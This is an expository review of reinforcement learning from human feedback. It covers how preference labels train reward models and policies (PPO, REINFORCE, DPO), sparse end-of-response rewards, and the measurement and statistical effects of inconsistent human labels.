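# Sparse rewards, inconsistent labels and reproducibility in reinforcement learning from human feedback

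## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which nobody can write down as a formula but most people recognize when they compare two answers. The method has three recurring difficulties. People disagree about which answer is better, so the judgements are inconsistent. The reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer or conversation, as a single number that doesn't show which words contributed to it. Teams that repeat a published recipe often get different results.

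*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the standard method. It divides the method into three processes: people evaluate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those evaluations, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the first model until its outputs score well with the second.

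### From a prompt to a preference label

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be one token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next one from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning has a general word for a rule that picks the next action, the policy, and here the policy is the language model itself. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

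$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per token, so a judgement about a whole response can change the probability of each token in it.

This section borrows a prompt from Zeng and colleagues, in which a student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. A model that has only been pretrained has learned only to continue text, and it may not answer such a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the day of the week on which 2009 began.

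Developers usually fix this with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers, called demonstrations, to a set of prompts, and the developers train the model to give those answers a higher probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classic example of the whole pipeline, OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. For the student, a demonstration might include an apology for the delay, a reason and a new deadline.

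Writing such answers is slow, and there is no single correct answer when it comes to tone or politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a reason for the next stage, in which people compare answers instead of writing them. The developers sample two responses to the student's question from the fine-tuned model. One is a draft of a courteous apology, and the other is the advice "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A labeler picks the first, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

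A comparison label carries little information. It does not record why the labeler preferred one response, and it usually does not record how strongly. In Anthropic's chat project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), labelers marked the strength of each preference, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The InstructGPT team got more comparisons from each prompt by having labelers rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The label is also purely relative. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, both responses may be wrong, and the chosen one need only be less wrong than the other.

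### The reward model

Nobody can ask a person to judge every response that the later training produces, so the developers train a reward model to predict the labels. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x, y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the scores to the labels. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

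$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that wins the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that loses. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the labeler has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. That chance rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. So if the courteous draft scores 1.4 and the curt one 0.4, the reward model predicts that about 73 labels in 100 will favor the courteous draft.

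Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic curve by assuming that a person perceives each response's true worth plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise is independent for each response and follows the bell-like standard Gumbel distribution, the formula above results. The Bradley–Terry model therefore allows for inconsistent labels, but only as slips by people who share the same underlying scores. These slips are common when two responses are close in quality and rare when they are far apart. Liu and colleagues stress that real labelers also differ in expertise, attention and values, which the model leaves out.

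Training the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed labels probable. For each labeled pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

and the developers minimize its average over the dataset. When the reward model ranks a pair as the labeler did, with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31. A tie costs 0.69, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction costs 1.31. The push on the scores grows in the same way: its size equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite label, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last. Training thus moves the scores most where the labels contradict them, whether or not the label was a careful one.

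The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and the InstructGPT team set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. For the same reason, a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This is one reason the training algorithms below all need to compare a score with an expected score.

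The Anthropic team checked whether the gaps between reward scores match how often people prefer one response to another. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve closely, while one also trained on comparisons about harmful content was slightly underconfident. Both results hold for responses like those in the training data, and the team found that the match got worse at high scores.

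### The reward that the policy receives

The last stage needs prompts but no new labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward is not the bare score, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a form that later projects took over:

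$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it started from. If the policy is ten times as likely as the frozen copy to write this response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term is therefore called the KL penalty.

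Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores deserve some trust. Opinions vary on how strong the penalty should be. The Anthropic team set the coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than a tenth of a point, and the team suspected it was unnecessary. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial, because text loses coherence when a policy is optimized for the score alone.

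Reinforcement learning divides an episode into steps, and in the usual setup each token is a step. The reward model scores only complete answers. In a summary of 40 tokens, the first 39 receive no score, and the whole score falls on the fortieth, a special token that marks the end of the text. The reward in RLHF is therefore called sparse. The reward before the last step is not always zero, because developers can calculate the KL penalty for each token and subtract it at that step, but the reward derived from human judgement still comes as a single number at the end. Stiennon and colleagues did not discount delayed rewards, so that number counts as fully for the first token as for the last. Researchers disagree about whether this arrangement harms learning.

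### PPO, REINFORCE and DPO

A value model predicts, from an unfinished response, the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. Suppose the policy has written the first line of the student's email and the value model predicts a final reward of 1.0. If the finished email receives 1.4, the continuation has an advantage of 0.4, and the algorithm makes its tokens more likely. If the email receives 0.7, the advantage is −0.3, and the algorithm makes those tokens less likely. In the summarization work, the value model was a separate network that began as a copy of the reward model.

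Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, works token by token. It estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each token with the help of the value model, and computes the ratio $f_t$ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the response. It then maximizes

$$\min\big(f_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(f_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

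With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Clipping limits each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. Training also takes a lot of memory. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the value model and the reward model.

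REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is much simpler. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues favor, the whole response is one action, and the update is

$$\big(R(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average reward so far in training. Every token in the response gets the same weight, and no value model is necessary. A variant, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to the same prompt and takes each one's baseline from the others. If four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares several responses to one prompt and also manages without a value model.

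Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the same KL-penalized objective and note that its best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

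$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad s_i = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big]$$

Here $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$, so $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that the policy implies for the preferred response and the other one. The loss is the same as the reward model's, but with log-probability ratios in place of the reward model's scores. For example, $\beta$ might be 0.1, and training might have made the preferred response about 148 times as likely as it was and the other about 148 times less likely. The implied gap between the scores is then 1, and the implied preference is 73%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO has no episode and therefore no end-of-episode reward, but a single label still covers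 two entire responses, and DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption just as much as the longer pipeline does.

### The end of a response and the end of a conversation

Chat adds a complication because one conversation contains several responses. If the student gets a draft, asks for a shorter one, and then asks for a new deadline in the text, the model has answered three times.

When the reward comes at the end of a response, training treats each answer separately. The policy receives the conversation so far as its prompt, writes one response and gets one score, and the episode ends. InstructGPT was trained this way. When the reward comes at the end of a conversation, the policy writes all three responses, with the student's messages in between, and gets one score after the third. That score can be high despite a poor second answer if the third is good, and a person or a program has to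 play the student during training. A label on a single turn concerns how people supply judgements, rather than when the policy gets its reward. A person sees two candidate replies partway through a conversation and chooses one.

Classic chat RLHF mostly combined labels on single turns with a reward at the end of each response. The Anthropic team asked its workers to choose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For training, the team turned each comparison into a prompt with two responses, and the reward model scored each response at its end. The policy then answered the same sort of prompts, one response at a time. Lambert describes this unrolling of a conversation into separate prompts as common practice, but adds that people often label only the last turn.

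The numbered steps in the Anthropic paper put the score at the end of each response, though the sentence just below them says that "a full conversation is one 'trajectory'", with a single reward at the end, which sounds like a score for the whole conversation. If each response is scored separately, a reply that pleases now but sends the conversation in a bad direction is not penalized, unless the labeler foresaw the problem and chose the other reply.

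### Human preferences and checkable rewards in 2026

RLHF was once nearly all that developers did to a model after pretraining. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert lists it as one of three methods, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third method, a program supplies the reward by checking whether a math answer is right or whether code passes its tests. According to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, open recipes added verifiable rewards after DPO in 2024, and reinforcement learning for reasoning became the centerpiece in 2025.

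*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable by a program whenever possible. A program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and gives a policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. This removes disagreement between labelers, but the reward is still sparse because a check on the final answer also gives a reward only at the end. The guide acknowledges that most open-ended helpfulness can't be checked this way. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method for those tasks, in which a language model grades each response against a list of explicit criteria and the grades are combined into one score. The result depends heavily on the grader.

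Outsiders cannot easily tell how large a part human preferences still play. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The estimate does not separate training on human preferences from the rest. Outsiders also do not know what share of the preference labels behind the latest models comes from people rather than from other AI systems. According to Lambert, no open model has yet been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

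## What it means for preference labels to be inconsistent

The Bradley–Terry model treats every inconsistent label as a random error, but labelers can also share a bias, hold different views, or answer without a stable preference. Collecting more labels for each comparison helps with only some of these problems.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

A slip is a wrong answer from someone who has a clear preference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a likely example from HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic's chat project. A user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the label favors the response "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

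A shared bias pushes most people's answers in the same direction for a reason unrelated to quality, so labels can agree with each other almost perfectly and still be wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects chose among four identical pairs of stockings. Subjects chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason.

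Real disagreement arises when people hold different but stable views. In the student email example, one labeler may find a formal apology courteous and another stiff. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. These effects were systematic but small. The raters' traits explained about 2% of the variance in the ratings, while features of the prompts explained about 27% in a separate analysis.

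The last kind is an answer without a stable preference behind it. In another HH-RLHF example, a user asks for help with a running routine, and the two responses are nearly the same question about what kind of running or program the user wants. The labeler still has to choose one. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. They also describe constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording or layout emphasizes.

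Taking a majority vote among more labelers reduces mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent and each labeler is right more often than wrong. If each labeler picks the better response 75% of the time, a majority vote of three picks it 84% of the time and a majority vote of five 90%. Majority voting also amplifies a bias that most labelers share. If 75% of labelers choose the poorer response because it is longer, a majority vote of five will choose it 90% of the time.

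When people really disagree, more labels give a better estimate of how they divide, but a majority vote discards the minority's view. With non-attitudes, more labels move the split toward 50–50, which is useful to know but does not reveal a preference that nobody has. Constructed preferences are harder to deal with, because averaging over people who all saw the same wording preserves the effect of that wording. Developers would have to vary the wording as well as the people.

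Averages can be very stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in model responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97 out of 1, so independent errors had largely canceled out. This test can't detect a bias that all the labelers shared, because the bias would appear in both halves.

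### What an agreement rate measures

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. Two early figures are still widely quoted, and Wang and colleagues cite both. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because one measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers and the other measures agreement among labelers doing the same job.

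It is tempting to read 63% agreement as 37% wrong labels. That would be correct if the researchers never made a mistake. If instead both sides are equally accurate and slip independently, with a probability $p$ of choosing the better response, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time. Nobody need be wrong at all, however. If the population divides 75 to 25 on every comparison because of real differences in taste, two people chosen at random will agree 62.5% of the time. And if everyone agrees on 26% of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest, the result is again 63%. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

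It also includes agreement by luck, because two people who flip coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both responses win equally often, 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 72.6% gives 0.45. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, also corrects for chance agreement and can be used with more than two people.

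Chance correction can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. In a check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but because one of them accepted everything, the agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, and kappa is 0. The annotators made only one rejection between them, so the data can't show whether they would recognize a bad pair.

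Ties make a larger difference in practice. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people from a graduate computer science course relabel 720 comparisons from the Anthropic data, with two people per comparison and "no preference" as an option. The two gave the same answer 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. When "no preference" from either person counted as compatible with any answer, agreement rose to 81%. The gap was wider in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people comparing research ideas gave the same answer only 44% of the time but avoided opposite answers 90% of the time.

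*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern among five people who judged 120 pairs of answers. Their alpha was 0.47 after the researchers excluded a sixth person who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the conflicts, one person called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, the average kappa was 0.68. Much of the apparent disagreement about which response is better is therefore about whether the difference is worth recording. When a form has no tie option, people must choose a side even if they are unsure, and the dataset doesn't record their doubt.

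Published agreement rates vary with such details. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support, uses as its reference point a 2023 finding that people agree about 63% of the time with ties and 81% without. (The match with Anthropic's 63% is a coincidence.) *TaP* (2025) reports two-person agreement of close to 80% on 300 samples and compares this with a usual range of 60% to 75%. Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. The tasks, the people and the treatment of ties all differ, so these numbers don't show whether labeling has become more reliable since 2022.

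### When people disagree with themselves

Different preferences can explain why two people disagree, but not why one person gives two different answers to the same question. To measure how often people contradict themselves, a project has to show the same person some items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes this check as a way to monitor labelers. Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so there is little evidence of how common the problem is.

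The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people prefer responses that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%, with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The rate was 74% among choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% among those marked "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, since close pairs should be less stable. But the sample is small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the gap between strong and weak preferences could be chance.

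Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether people's preferences stayed consistent when the question changed. Participants rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same two responses. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched that person's own choice 60% of the time, while two different people's choices matched 59% of the time. With ties treated as compatible, the rates were 88% and 81%. Asking the question differently thus changed the answers almost as much as asking a different person. Only about a quarter of the comparisons that sharply divided people in one format also did so in the other.

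Raters can have good reasons to change their answers. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed eight people for two weeks and asked them to rate model responses again, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Some changed their ratings because they had since run the code, cooked the recipe or checked the claim elsewhere. These later ratings were better informed, so it would be wrong to treat the difference as noise.

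Wu's experiment tested whether people know what they chose. Fifty participants compared pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In four of each participant's trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response under a heading that said the participant had selected it. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant who had preferred a response linking Lucifer's name to the planet Venus was shown the other response and praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained an error. Still, 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some of the explanations fit the original choice. The page did not show the two responses side by side, so participants had to rely on memory. The result shows that people readily accept a false record of their choice, but the experiment did not test how often they would choose differently if asked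 again.

### Whether the labels record preferences at all

In *Position*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from such inconsistencies. They argue that many answers in RLHF datasets express no genuine preference, and that developers should identify these before deciding how to combine the answers. They distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences and measurement artifacts, such as answers from people who misread the task. They expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and don't claim that all labels are suspect.

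Their evidence comes from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with language models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up project, each participant scored replies from up to four models to an opening prompt. At each later turn, they scored two more replies from the model whose first reply they had scored highest. They used a sliding scale from 1 to 100 but couldn't see the numbers. For PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately filled that dataset with borderline cases.

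Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median inconsistency rate per person was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

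They then looked at 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given different scores to an identical reply from the same model. In the best-known case, the user wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about such content. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one participant gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

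The team acknowledges that the 57% does not estimate how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on judgment. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their rule that people cannot plausibly have preferences about such content.

The scores also may not come from separate occasions, although the paper states that they do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that participants rated exact duplicates when one prompt in a conversation received two or more identical replies. If the "Hello" scores arose this way, they show careless scoring in one sitting rather than an opinion that changed over time.

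The headline rates also have problems. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, so some of the differences in score may reflect real differences in the text. The pooled rate of 19.9% is also much lower than the median of 56.4%. This could happen if a few people supplied many consistent pairs, but the median may instead have been computed from a larger pool. An appendix reports a robustness check at the same similarity threshold that covers 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them count as inconsistent, which is close to the median. The larger pool probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which participants had been asked to score differently. The median is therefore weak evidence that a typical participant contradicted themselves more often than not.

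In PluriHarms, the 673 cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for instance because it concerned younger children. In about 106 cases, people rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, and these sensible differences are counted among the 240 "inconsistent" cases. The three equivalent pairs are a better measure of inconsistency. Their ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

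Two of those pairs also show what averaging can do. One asked how to find weaknesses in an app, first in the words of a security researcher and then in those of a student of penetration testing. About 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average hardly moved, from 48.2 to 49.3. The other asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in two different wordings. A similar share of people, 24%, changed their rating by more than 30 points, including one who went from 100 to 0. Here the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. So the individual shifts canceled out in one case, while in the other the wording moved people in the same direction, and a larger crowd would not have removed the effect. (A skeptic could reply that the second reactor prompt, which asks for maximum power, sounds less like sabotage and deserved a lower rating.)

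Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out high-inconsistency raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. They gave each person an inconsistency ratio, which compares how much the person's ratings vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. People below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than people above it.

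This ratio does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates a mild question about child safety low and a dangerous one high gets a worse ratio than someone who rates both high, and Li and colleagues built the prompts to range from mild to severe. The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the simulation in the appendix, which drew five raters at a time. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, whereas the published figure would fit either the sum of the two counts or 17 flips among about 91 prompts. Some flips would occur with any five raters, especially on borderline prompts, and the appendix gives no comparison with randomly chosen halves.

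The whole analysis is also limited because both datasets contain ratings, while most RLHF uses choices between two responses. A person's scores can shift by 20 points from day to day without changing which of two responses scores higher. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and the two formats in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study are closer to the labels that reward models learn from. They also show considerable instability, so inconsistency remains a concern even though the particular percentages are unreliable.

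### Whether a better noise model is enough

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that people were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but inattention would still explain some of the paper's examples, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

A more serious objection is that statisticians already have the tools for all this. A reward model can have a separate reliability for each labeler and a separate difficulty for each item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes this approach, with a probability of a flipped label that depends on the prompt and the two responses. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' true scores and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a flip, the probability that the label favors the first response is

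$$(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

When $\epsilon$ is 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When $\epsilon$ is one half, the result is 50% whatever the scores are, so the label carries no information. That is a fair description of a non-attitude. A training method given $\epsilon$ would give the label no weight, without needing a theory about what the labeler had in mind.

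Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that the categories need different treatment because a non-attitude should be discarded, while a confusing question should be rewritten. They add that the inconsistency they found leans toward lower harm ratings, and that a standard noise model handles errors in one direction poorly. The doubts about the inconsistency ratio make this second argument weaker than the first.

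The objection is right about what a noise model can represent, but such a model also has to learn $\epsilon$ from data. Suppose 60% of labels favor one response. This could come from a score gap of 0.4 with no flips, or from a huge gap with 40% of labels flipped. The formula gives the same probability in both cases, and most comparisons have only one label anyway. Assumptions about which items resemble each other can provide some of the missing information. Repeating questions to the same person would show whether the answers are stable, and rewording them would show whether the answers depend on presentation. Neither would expose a bias that stays the same in every version of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget.

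### What an estimated noise ratio measures

Some papers give a single figure for the share of bad labels in a dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published estimates for five datasets:

| Dataset | Labeled by | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
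| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues obtained these numbers with Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labeling errors, and did not ask the labelers again. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that example, and flags the label if the classifier is confident enough in a different answer. The noise ratio is the share of samples flagged, so it measures how often the labels contradict the classifier's predictions from the text. Wrong labels raise the ratio, but so do correct labels that are hard for the classifier to predict.

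The way each dataset was labelled explains much of the range. Pan and colleagues use reward models that score one response at a time. This suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include direct scores for single responses, such as helpfulness or the severity of a harm. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won, so a winner can still be poor and a loser can still be good. A classifier that sees only the winner may reasonably classify it as bad, and the program then flags a label that was correct as a comparison. The figure for SHP, nearly 48%, is close to what a classifier would produce by guessing between two equally common answers. This suggests that the classifier could predict very little about that dataset. It doesn't show that half the labels are wrong.

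Other methods give lower figures for the same data. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the models' average scores favored the response labeled as worse in about 25% of comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025), which also counts labels that a reward model contradicts, reports 25% for HH-RLHF and 20% for TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. These methods compare the two responses directly, which may be why their figure for HH-RLHF is well below 39%. When Wang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4, it agreed with 16% of the 500 labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, 54% of those where the two responses scored about the same, and 96% of those that the scores supported most strongly. So the most strongly contradicted labels are probably mostly errors, while many of those near the middle concern pairs with no clear winner.

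A low ratio does not guarantee good labels either. If all labelers favor longer responses, a classifier will learn to predict that preference, so it will not cause the program to flag the labels. The same is true of systematic mistakes by an AI judge. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Errors that follow a regular pattern can be easy to predict, so a method that searches for unpredictable labels may miss them.

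## What inconsistent labels do to the reward model and the trained model

### Labels flipped at random

The simplest version of the flipped-label formula has a single flip rate $e$ for every comparison. If a careful labeler would prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, the recorded label favors A either when that judgement stands or when a flip reverses a judgement for B:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

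If the true probability of preferring one response is $p = 0.9$ and each label is flipped with probability $e = 0.25$, the observed probability is 0.7. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry model is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so replacing 0.9 with 0.7 shrinks it from about 2.2 to 0.85. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting reward model follows this formula when flips are random.

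Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so A stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. Its lead shrinks, however, and the loss function shows why. At a gap of 2.2, each label for A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.1, and each label for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. If 70 labels favor A and 30 favor B, the total downward push is larger, so the gap shrinks until the two pushes balance at 0.85, where 70 × 0.3 equals 30 × 0.7.

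A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. If 60% of careful labels favor response A, a majority vote needs about 65 labels to pick A 95% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, only 55% favor A and the vote needs about 270. When a fraction $e$ of the labels is flipped, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, and somewhat faster for pairs where careful labels strongly favor one response.

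| Flip rate $e$ | Labels favoring A when $p = 0.9$ | Score gap | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

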